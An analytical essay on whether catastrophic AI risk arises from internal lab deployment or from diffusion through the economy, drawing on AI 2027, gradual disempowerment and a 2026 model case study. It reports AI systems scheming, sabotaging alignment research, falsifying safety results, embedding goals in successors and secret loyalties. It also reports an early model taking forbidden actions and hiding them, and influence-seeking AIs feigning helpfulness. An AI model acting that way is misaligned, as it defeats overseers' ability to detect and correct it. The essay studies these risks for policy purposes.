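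A problem can arise inside the lab without being a risk of internal deployment. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a cause of a disease as something without which the disease would not have occurred when it did, with other conditions fixed. By that standard, selling the agent was a cause of the harm to the hospital, but using it inside the company was not, because the hospital would have suffered the same harm if the developer's staff had never used it.

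This case also usually lacks a point of no return, because the hospital can restore its records and the company can fix or withdraw the agent. It would become a catastrophe only if many vital institutions relied on the same model and failed together. Testing before release is a sensible precaution here, and the hospital can also limit what the agent is allowed to do.

If the head of an AI company uses an internal model to seize power, the risk starts inside the lab, but the best precautions may lie outside it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes an executive who orders the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Those models pass the loyalty on to later generations, until the military deploys systems that stage a coup. This route needs both internal and external deployment. The point of no return might come when no remaining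 employee could notice the plan, or only when the military accepts the systems without detecting their loyalty. The executive could instead keep the most capable model private and use it to hack military robots or develop new weapons, which would require no external deployment.

A company can audit its models for secret loyalties and build security that even its senior executives can't bypass. Governments can buy military AI from several independent suppliers and make sure no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought warns that a powerful leader could remove many precautions on the way to seizing power, but couldn't remove all of them alone. A company executive, for example, can't simply switch off government oversight.

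The risk of an economy that slowly stops needing human workers comes closest to being external in every sense. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that about 60% of US GDP has gone to paying for labor for over a century. If firms replaced most workers with AI, people would lose their main source of income and the leverage that strikes give them. They would then lose much of their influence over what the economy produces. No single company would have to cause this. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity as a whole could lose control through many local decisions to delegate, many of them rational. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this loss of influence.

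The point of no return is hardest to find in this case. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much more than using AI that institutions would have no reason to try. The threshold would depend on how fast AI progresses and how much work institutions had delegated. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly count disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Nobody has measured such a threshold, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect the decline until they have given up their authority.

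### What it takes for one location to dominate

People who agree on how to define a risk's location can still disagree about which location dominates, because "dominates" could mean accounting for most of the probability of catastrophe, most of the expected harm, or most of the harm that precautions could prevent.

Whether the internal or external risk is greater can depend on how risk is measured. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an internal catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people and a 5% chance of an external one that kills 500 million. The external risk is greater by probability, but the internal risk is greater by expected harm, with 80 million expected deaths against 25 million. If precautions could eliminate a tenth of the internal risk and half of the external risk, they would prevent 8 million expected deaths from the internal catastrophe and 12.5 million from the external one,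 so the external risk ranks higher by preventable harm. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would rule out could accept these probabilities and still rank the internal risk far higher on both measures of harm.

Shares of preventable harm can also add up to more than 100%. In a hypothetical example from Rothman and Greenland, people who both smoke and drink get head and neck cancer at a rate of 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. If they didn't smoke, the rate would be 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of the cases. If they didn't drink, it would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The shares overlap because some cases require both causes, and removing either would prevent them. Likewise, if a takeover requires both a misaligned internal AI and the release of its successor, preventing either one would prevent the takeover, so all of the risk could correctly be attributed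 to internal deployment and also to external deployment.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that a company need only show that its internal deployment adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. By this standard, internal use can become less risky as public models catch up, even if nothing changes inside the company.

People can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a risk lies inside or outside the lab, because they compare different cases. Rothman and Greenland describe two farmers whose birds develop yellow legs only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several breeds, sees yellow legs in only one, and concludes that the trait is genetic. The other keeps only the susceptible breed, feeds some of the birds white corn, and concludes that the trait comes from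 their diet. Similarly, someone who compares AI companies with different internal safeguards may attribute a risk to the lab, while someone who compares countries that adopt the same models at different rates may attribute it to society. Other disagreements are factual, such as whether tests can expose a misaligned model before its release.

From here on, a risk is internal if internal deployment takes the world past the point of no return, and external if external deployment does. Of the four meanings, this is the most useful for a debate about takeoff speed, because speed affects how long people have to notice and correct a problem. One kind of risk dominates if it accounts for most of the probability of catastrophe. The theft of an unreleased model doesn't fit neatly into either category. Where precautions are best placed is a separate question.

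## The argument from fast takeoff to risk inside the lab

If takeoff lasts only months, most of it could happen inside one company before the public can use any of the systems involved. The argument that internal risk would then dominate has four premises:

1. The strongest AI systems exist first inside the company that builds them.
2. Once those systems do the research, progress outruns release, so the internal-public gap widens.
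3. The goals and loyalties of the systems that run the research loop carry over to their successors.
4. People outside the company cannot see what is happening, or cannot act in time.

If all four are true, internal deployment settles the outcome before release, as in the two-step takeover described earlier.

### The argument as a story

The best-known version is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three coauthors published in April 2025. Lifland retells it in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In early 2026, AI agents at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, speed up its software progress to 1.5 times the rate humans would achieve alone. By early 2027, the agents have nearly automated coding, and China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model. The research loop then takes the company from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

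Late in 2027, a model called Agent-4 takes over all of OpenBrain's AI R&D. Within months it builds Agent-5, a misaligned successor. As *Beware delaying public deployment* points out, only the company and a few senior officials can see this happening. Everyone else has models that are months out of date, which is partly why nobody responds effectively.

Inside the company, the AIs seem to be sabotaging research on how to align them. An employee quits and leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down, knowing that China is only a few months behind. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and the AIs, which now do all the research, align the next generation to their own goals. In the other, the company pauses briefly and switches to a safer way of building AI. The new systems seem to be aligned, but the company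 has had only a few months to check.

Outsiders learn of the problem through the leak, but a close rival leaves them little time to deal with it, so secrecy isn't essential to the story. Lifland says he and his coauthors tried to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took much longer to solve, but found none that seemed realistic.

He also says the authors tried to choose what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned, and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. He recalls giving the AIs' specific goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. *AI 2027* therefore shows how the four premises could fit together, but it isn't evidence for any of them.

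In the same month, Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety organization Apollo Research, described two ways that ungoverned internal deployment could end in catastrophe. In one, a company automates its research with a scheming AI, meaning one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company might even replace its safety researchers with it. The AI's work gives it access to code, chips and other resources, which it uses to gain more without anyone noticing.

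In the other scenario, an intelligence explosion inside a company gives that company enormous power before the rest of society realizes it. This could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly, even if the AI is aligned and does exactly what the company's leaders want.

### What happens before release

A company has to build a model before it can release it, so the strongest systems will exist inside the company first whether takeoff is fast or slow. This matters only if serious harm can begin before release.

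METR argued in January 2025 that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and an AI agent with unintended goals can sabotage research or copy itself onto outside computers. Many AI companies' safety policies focused on testing models before release, but tests that come after months of internal use can't prevent any of this. Focusing on tests before release makes sense for cars, toys and medicines, which mainly endanger the people who use them. METR thought powerful AI was more like dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strict security long before anyone deploys them. It still considered tests before release necessary, because they can stop outsiders from using a model to commit crimes or build weapons.

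The time before release can be long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that staff could use an early version of the model from February 24, 2026. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic let selected organizations that maintain important software use the model, but only for cybersecurity work.

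The public had to wait until June 9, 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview, for Anthropic to release a successor, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use. When a user asks about certain subjects, such as some areas of cybersecurity, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed, only to a small group of partners.

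Within days of Fable 5's release, Anthropic suspended both models because of an export control directive from the US Department of Commerce. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. By then, more than four months had passed since Anthropic's staff first used a model of this class.

Some models may never be released. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model noticeably better than its other models at many of the company's tasks. Staff were using it heavily, along with Mythos 5. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release.

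### Can release keep up with progress?

The release lag is the time between a model's first use inside a company and its release to the public. If the lag and the pace of progress are steady, the gap in capability is one multiplied by the other:

internal-public gap = release lag × pace of progress

The gap between a company's internal and released models can be measured in months of progress at today's pace. If the company releases each model four months after building it, the gap today is four months. If its research becomes ten times faster and the release lag stays the same, the gap grows to 40 months, even though the company has not become more secretive.

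| Pace compared with today | Gap with a four-month lag | Lag needed to keep the gap at four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 times | 8 months | 2 months |
| 10 times | 40 months | 12 days |

Forty months before December 2026, Anthropic's staff were still copying snippets of code out of a chatbot. A forty-month gap between internal and public models would leave the public with something like those chatbots while the company used today's agents.

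The gap would reach 40 months only after the faster pace had lasted four months. In the 17-month acceleration calculated earlier from Chan and colleagues' figures, software doubles about four and a half times in the last four months. Those doublings would take about 20 months at today's pace, so the gap would be about 20 months when the pace reached ten times today's.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. At that rate, a four-month lag would equal about eight months of progress at the old pace. But METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, so the lag could equal about four and a half to nearly 12 months of progress at the old pace.

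A faster pace doesn't widen the gap if the lag shrinks just as quickly. AI could help a company test its models and build safeguards. If this also made release ten times faster, the gap would stay at four months. But some of the work can't easily speed up that much. Software companies need time to fix the flaws that a model like Mythos Preview can find, and their customers need time to install the fixes. Officials may also want to examine a model before the public gets it. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the US government restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well as Fable 5. If more capable models seem more dangerous, companies and governments may hold them back for longer, and the lag could grow as the pace increases.

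Mythos shows that the gap between internal and public models can widen, but not that the research loop will widen it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found that, judging by the model's score on an index of many benchmarks, Anthropic seemed to have made about half a year's normal progress in two months. Anthropic attributed the jump to factors other than AI speeding up its research. It then widened the gap by delaying the model's release, mainly because of what outsiders might do with it.

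**Companies need revenue.** A company that keeps its best models to itself loses customers to rivals that release theirs. At their August 2026 earning rates, OpenAI and Anthropic would together lose about $35 billion in revenue over four months without sales. They also need money for chips. These pressures help explain why the public got a Mythos-class model after three and a half months rather than not at all.

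But a company can keep selling one model while it uses a better one internally. Customers can compare only the models on sale, so competition forces a company to release something slightly better than what its rivals sell, and that model may be far behind the company's best. The pressure to release is also weaker in a fast takeoff. A company that expects to need new data centers for the next ten years needs customers to help pay for them, whereas one that expects its existing chips to produce superintelligence by next spring might accept a few months of lost sales.

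A released model may also be less useful for AI research than the internal version. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that, at launch, Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard that made it less helpful when it detected someone trying to build a competing frontier AI. Such a release gives most customers the model's full abilities but does less to close the gap between the lab and outsiders in AI R&D, where the research loop occurs.

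In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated that on December 3, 2026, the best model anyone could download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. If outsiders can soon run almost equally good models on their own computers, no company can keep advanced AI to itself for long.

But Raschka compared Kimi with models that the public could already use. If companies' best internal models are three and a half months ahead of those, as in the Mythos case, the open model is six or seven months behind the frontier. At ten times today's pace, a rival that stays three months behind the leader would also lag by 30 months of progress at today's rate, and it would fall further behind if the leader's better AI sped up the leader's research even more. Followers also depend partly on release, because they can train their own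 models on a public model's outputs but not on a secret model's.

Close rivals make it harder for one company to dominate the others, but they do less to prevent loss of control, because each company that runs the research loop could start a chain of misaligned systems. In *AI 2027*, the reason not to slow down is that a rival is close behind.

### Do goals carry over?

The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on misaligned AIs being able to shape the next generation. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways they could do this. An AI that writes training data for its successor could embed goals in the data. One that runs safety experiments could falsify the results. Companies also use AI models to judge the behavior of other models during training, and a misaligned judge could fail to report misbehavior. Some of this could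 happen without a plan, since a judge with poor standards will reward answers that meet those standards.

A misaligned AI may be unable to pass on its goals to a successor. It became misaligned because its developers did not know how to give an AI the goals they wanted, and it may not know how either. If it doesn't, it has a reason to avoid building a more capable successor, or at least to delay. In *AI 2027*, the AIs can align their successors because they are already doing all the research. That is plausible for an AI much better than humans at alignment, but less plausible for the first AI that can automate the research.

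Mythos Preview provides some evidence that flaws can persist through testing. Before letting staff use an early version in tools that act on the company's computers, Anthropic restricted it to a small group for 24 hours of testing. A team ran about a dozen checks in parallel, found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behavior appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. In a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, the model took reckless or forbidden actions to complete its tasks, and in rare cases it tried to hide what it had done.

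Anthropic found no hidden goal behind these incidents and concluded that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unwanted means. It adjusted the training several times and considers the final version much better but not perfect. The flaw got past the first check but did not carry over unchanged to later versions, because people noticed it and had time to respond. They had 42 days between first internal use and the announcement in April. At ten times today's pace, a company would make about 14 months of progress in 42 days, and the flawed model could have done much of the work on its replacement before anyone understood the problem.

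Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that AI would speed up safety research too. If safety and capability research both became ten times faster, each new model could get as much safety work as models get now. AI agents have already done well on an open safety problem at Anthropic, although humans chose the problem and decided how to score the results. Faster safety research might let a company fix an early misaligned system before it could influence many successors.

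This works only if the company can trust the AIs that do the safety research. A scheming AI could do excellent work on everything except the methods that would expose it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have compelling reasons to trust it. Human review would avoid that problem, but humans don't get faster when the AIs do. Chan and colleagues add that people could lose the expertise to find and fix problems as they become less involved in the research.

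The claim that goals carry over from one AI to its successor doesn't depend on takeoff speed. A misaligned AI could corrupt its successor over three years as well as over three weeks. Speed affects how many generations appear before people discover the misalignment, and therefore how likely people are to stop it from being passed on.

### Can outsiders see and act in time?

When Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the American and British government institutes that test AI models examined them only before external release. The institutes had no way to track or assess the systems companies used internally for research. Clymer and colleagues call the resulting danger "adaptation lag", in which governance and safety measures fall behind rapidly changing capabilities. They estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If a company began preparing them only when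 the 17-month acceleration started, it would finish after the pace had increased tenfold.

Outsiders can now see more of what happens inside labs. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. But Anthropic could redact any information that was not public, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

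METR also checked part of Anthropic's August risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days after the date it was assessing. That delay is tolerable at today's pace of progress, but if progress were ten times faster, the delay would span about three years' worth of progress at today's pace, and the verdict would be about a system that no longer mattered.

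Governments can act quickly once they see a reason to. The US Commerce Department got Fable 5 withdrawn within days, but that model was already on sale and its abilities were public knowledge. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the department's order may also have delayed internal use, but didn't delay development. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for R&D or don't specify which measurements companies should report. These gaps could be closed without a slower takeoff. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually cover more than public or commercial release.

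Even a fully informed government may have trouble keeping up. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Defenses against cyberattacks might keep pace more easily because, like the attacks, they are largely software. Checks between companies, states and branches of government prevent the concentration of power only while no side can vastly outthink the others.

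**Narrow abilities may come first.** AI could become superhuman at mathematics or cyberattacks long before it matches humans at everything, which would give society a warning and time to respond. As a small example, Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its cyber abilities and gave defenders early access, well before any AI could take over the world.

AI R&D may be among the narrow abilities that AI systems gain early. Chan and colleagues think companies might automate it before most other work, because it is largely digital, has many clear measures of success and would give them a major competitive advantage. An AI that was superhuman at AI research but mediocre at politics could still build a successor that was good at both. The years of warning would help only if they came before AI began to accelerate AI research, and if people recognized them as a warning.

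**Gaining real-world power takes time.** The physical delays described earlier would give people some leverage over even a superintelligent AI, because it would still depend on them for electricity and chips, and they could turn it off.

In *AI 2027*, physical delays postpone the harm but not the point of no return, because the people who could turn the misaligned AIs off don't want to. The AIs become useful to companies and governments, spend 2028 and 2029 building robots and factories with official approval, and kill most people only once they no longer need human help. The objection from physical delays is stronger if someone can still expose the AIs during those years and persuade leaders to stop trusting them. An AI that tried to seize power at once, while it still needed human help, would also be easier to stop.

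### What speed adds to the argument

A faster takeoff makes it more likely that AI progress outpaces public release and that outsiders act too late. The strongest systems always start inside a company, whatever the takeoff speed, and speed has little bearing on whether an AI can pass on its goals. Secrecy can keep outsiders from acting even when progress is slow. A slow takeoff would therefore weaken the argument without removing every danger of internal deployment.

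For internal risk to dominate, there must also be a substantial chance that the first AI to run the research loop is misaligned or serves a few people who would abuse its power. The argument's four premises leave this assumption out. If the AI instead has good goals and they carry over, internal deployment might settle the outcome in humanity's favor.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that the systems running the loop have dangerous goals or loyalties that will carry over, and that the chance of outsiders failing to stop them in time is 70% in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slow one. The risk of an internal catastrophe is then 21% if takeoff is fast and 3% if it is slow. If the risk of an external catastrophe is 10% either way, internal risk exceeds external risk only in the fast takeoff, as the thesis predicts.

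If the chance of dangerous goals or loyalties is only 5%, the internal risk is 3.5% even in a fast takeoff, and the external risk is larger at both speeds. Two people could therefore agree about how fast AI will improve and still disagree about whether internal or external deployment is riskier, because one trusts the companies and their systems more than the other does.

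## The argument from slow takeoff to risk across the economy

If takeoff lasts years or decades, most of the world will be using powerful AI long before anyone builds a superintelligence. The argument that external risk would then dominate has three premises:

1. No single company pulls far ahead of its rivals or the public.
2. AI gains most of its power over the world through its use in the economy and the state.
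3. The harm it does therefore depends on how and where people use it, and on the incentives they face.

The first premise is likely if progress is slow, because a release lag of a few months leaves public models only slightly behind internal ones. The second is plausible because a model that nobody uses controls no budget, customers or soldiers. It gains influence when firms let it choose their suppliers and ministries let it draft their rules. In support of the third, the same model could help one police force find burglars and another find dissidents, and no test of the model would show how each force uses it.

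These premises imply that the danger lies outside the lab, but they don't determine how great it is. Kulveit and colleagues start from similar premises and fear that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also start from similar premises, but think society can absorb AI roughly as it absorbed electricity and the internet.

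### An early version of the pessimistic case

Christiano described a gradual catastrophe in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his example, trial and error can find messages that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't help Bob decide whether he should, because no quick measurement shows whether his vote will lead to the kind of society he wants. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expected it to become much better at persuading Bob than at helping him decide.

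Institutions already favor goals they can measure, and AI would push them further that way. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might end up suppressing them, and a company that uses it to raise profits might manipulate its customers and regulators. For a while, people would notice and choose better metrics. Eventually, the system would become too complicated for them to correct without more AI, which would also be pursuing something measurable. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer.

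Christiano also worried about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system has a good reason to do well in training, so training might select it by accident. It would then behave helpfully as long as that gained it more influence. Once the world relied too heavily on automation to recover from many systems failing together, a war or serious cyberattack could set off a cascade of failures in which the influence-seeking systems stopped cooperating.

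Christiano was imagining fairly broad deployment, which he thought became less likely the faster takeoff went. In a fast enough takeoff, he expected essentially the same problems, "just occurring within an AI lab rather than across the world", and he thought they would be worse if progress were relatively fast. A slow takeoff would therefore move the danger out of the lab and reduce it, but he was still scared of a takeoff that left people several years to respond.

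### Why institutions look after people

The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require AI that seeks influence, and could happen even if every system did what its designers intended.

Institutions serve people reasonably well today, partly because people steer them by voting, striking or boycotting. Institutions also need people to function, so they have to keep people alive and fairly willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering. It is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has had it.

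In a rich country, a woman can easily buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because someone pays her to work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so companies have a strong reason to find out what people like her want. If AI does her job for less, she loses her wages, and companies have much less reason to care what she wants.

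Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A state funded by taxes on its citizens does better if they are educated and productive, and it relies on most of them to obey without force. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside while it overthrows him. Autonomous weapons lack the family ties that can make soldiers unwilling to fire.

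Ideas have always spread through human minds, so a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls it a great point that culture could, until now, evolve only in ways that kept people economically productive, and therefore alive. If AI systems also created ideas and passed them on to each other, a harmful ideology could outlive its human followers.

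### How AI could remove the pressure

This outcome could come about without anyone wanting it. Suppose firms that keep people in charge of decisions grow by 3% a year, while firms that leave decisions to AI grow by 13% and start with 5% of the market. The AI-run firms will have half of the market after about 32 years, even if no firm changes its policy. If the AI-run firms grow by 30% a year instead, it will take about 13 years. In practice, many of the other firms would notice and switch.

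Expectations of automation can speed it up. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, and employers who can't find skilled people have another reason to use AI. Wages may be a poor early warning. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise in the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete.

In the milder outcome, people stay rich through investments or government payments but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can't afford necessities even though the economy looks wealthy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and unmet basic needs. It concludes that much of this risk would have to be managed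 downstream, through how society integrates AI and provides for people.

Governments could tax AI companies and share the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift the problem onto the state. Citizens would become more dependent on the state because they would live on its payments, while the state would need them less because it would no longer rely on their taxes. Asking the state to protect people from AI propaganda has a similar drawback, because a government that decides which messages people may see also gains power over what they think of it. More direct democracy would give voters more control over the state, but that would help less if AI were already manipulating them.

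Influence in one area also brings influence in others. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI would have similar reasons to fight rules that protect human jobs. A country that adopted such rules on its own could fall behind countries that didn't.

Gradual disempowerment could still happen quickly. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, cites a summary of the paper that puts the process at perhaps five to ten years, and thinks the point of no return could come even sooner. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He thinks this would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. This is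 Critch's own estimate, and others who accept the mechanism could reasonably choose a much lower probability.

### Could people keep control through ownership and votes?

A retired couple can live comfortably on their savings. If people owned all the AI systems, perhaps everyone could live that way, with courts to protect their property and elections to decide how to share the income.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, cites history as a reason for doubt. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. A LessWrong discussion, *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, has a bleaker analogy in which monkeys own index funds. Companies and governments keep bidding up the price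 of forest land or taxing it, and the monkeys' human advocates become a small, weak constituency. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell their land and then go broke paying rent.

The aristocrats' decline is better evidence that humans could lose influence than that they could be ruined, because many aristocrats stayed rich and the people who overtook them were other humans with much the same needs. The monkeys fare worse because nobody with real power shares their interests. Which comparison fits AI better depends on whether AI systems will keep acting for human owners or come to control wealth themselves.

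The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), asked when humans were ever in control. He pointed out that any individual already has almost no bargaining power if society unites against him, but societies rarely do this except to extreme criminals. He saw no reason to expect AIs in China and America to collude against humans, and thought lasting checks and balances were much more likely.

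thezvi replies that the scenario doesn't require AIs to collude. An owner who wants to make money may do better by giving an AI a budget and leaving it alone. Owners who insist on approving every decision then lose to those who don't, and more and more wealth ends up under the control of AIs that nobody supervises. This reply assumes that supervision costs more than it saves. If unsupervised AIs often wasted money or broke the law, competition would favor the owners who kept an eye on them.

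**AI advisers.** People might also use AI to defend their interests. If everyone had an AI adviser that understood the economy and was loyal to them, it could tell shareholders when managers were misleading them and warn voters that a new law would weaken their influence. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates to represent people. thezvi thinks asking an aligned superintelligence how to prevent disempowerment could work, but warns that the advice might come too late if people had already taken irreversible steps.

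Good advice doesn't give people bargaining power. An adviser could warn truck drivers that they were about to lose the ability to strike, but they would still lose it. Even if everyone understood where the economy was heading, each firm and country might still gain by going a little further. Advisers could help them negotiate an agreement to stop, but the richest people would probably have the most capable advisers and could use them to stay ahead. Christiano's worry also applies, because a company can easily measure whether customers like an adviser, but not whether it serves them well.

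It isn't obvious why gradual disempowerment would be permanent. If AI systems still obey the law, a parliament can order companies to hire people again. The order would fail if the AI systems refused to comply, which would be a loss of control, or if a few people used AI to block it, which would be a concentration of power. Gradual disempowerment might then be a path to those catastrophes rather than a separate one. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents the paper on gradual disempowerment as useful partly because it helps show how competition contributes to both.

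In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. He thought people would eventually be unable to go back, because they would have no other options and because the AI workers could stop them. If the AI workers did stop them, that would be a takeover, as the objection predicts. But the lack of other options could be enough even if the AI workers obeyed every order. If nobody still knew how to run the power grid, a country that dismissed its AI workers might lose its electricity, and it would also fall behind any rival that kept them. Its parliament might therefore never dare to order the dismissal, even though it still could.

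This dispute matters less for where the risk lies. Even if the process ended in a takeover or a coup, the spread of AI through the economy and the state would already have taken the world past the point of no return, so the risk would still come from external deployment.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for showing society sliding toward catastrophe, with each change reinforcing the others and no meaningful opposition. Real people form movements and demand new laws, often in response to what they expect to happen. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expect advanced AI might cause an upheaval before it arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

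Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who resist AI will lose out to those who adopt it, and that states could use AI to predict and suppress protests. But these obstacles mainly arise late in the process. Early on, companies still need workers and governments still need soldiers, so a movement that began then would have much more leverage. Jedlička's objection is a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that society is safe, because a violent conflict over AI could also be a disaster.

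### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their more optimistic view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so they still expect it to transform the economy, but over decades and with people staying in control.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes four stages that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use one. Diffusion, the spread of that use through society, can require firms to reorganize and lawmakers to change the rules, so a breakthrough in methods may take a long time to affect most people's lives.

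Electricity is their main historical example. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity still had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners saw large gains only once they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Safety concerns slow the development and adoption of AI further. AlphaZero, an AI system that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because an error on a real road can kill someone. Hospitals also have reasons for caution. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the company Epic, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases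 in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system and it can't remove them by improving its own design. They conclude that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it.

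That conclusion doesn't settle whether the risk is internal or external. A company that uses a model to design the next one has deployed it internally. Narayanan and Kapoor can place the risk outside the lab only if the external limits also hold against whatever this research produces. The limits set by drug approval and factory construction would probably hold for a while, but a model can find flaws in widely used software without either.

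### Handling accidents and misuse where they happen

*AI as Normal Technology* gives the companies that develop and deploy AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents, and regulators the job of filling the gaps. Self-driving cars are an encouraging case. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its license, and Uber, whose safety culture was lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is part of why some of these companies did better commercially than others.

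They admit that social media went differently. When a car hits someone, people can usually tell which company is responsible, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done. Market forces didn't fix the problem, and regulators were slow to act. Gradual disempowerment would probably resemble social media more than car crashes, because it would have no obvious victim and no single company responsible.

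Narayanan and Kapoor argue that misuse is hard to prevent inside a model. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email often has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the attack later, whoever wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening attempts to obtain dangerous materials as a defense against biological weapons. They also point out that restricting a model can deprive defenders of a useful tool.

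Anthropic's decision to give defenders early access to Mythos Preview supports part of this argument, but the company also kept the model from the public in the meantime. Defenses at the point of use work best when defenders have time to prepare, and they might not have that time in a fast takeoff.

Narayanan and Kapoor are similarly skeptical of catastrophes from misaligned AI. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it stole them, they argue, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. This reasonably describes how a bank or hospital might adopt AI. But an AI company may put a new model to work on its successor within weeks. As described earlier, Anthropic's staff saw Mythos Preview's most worrying behavior only after the model had passed a 24-hour check.

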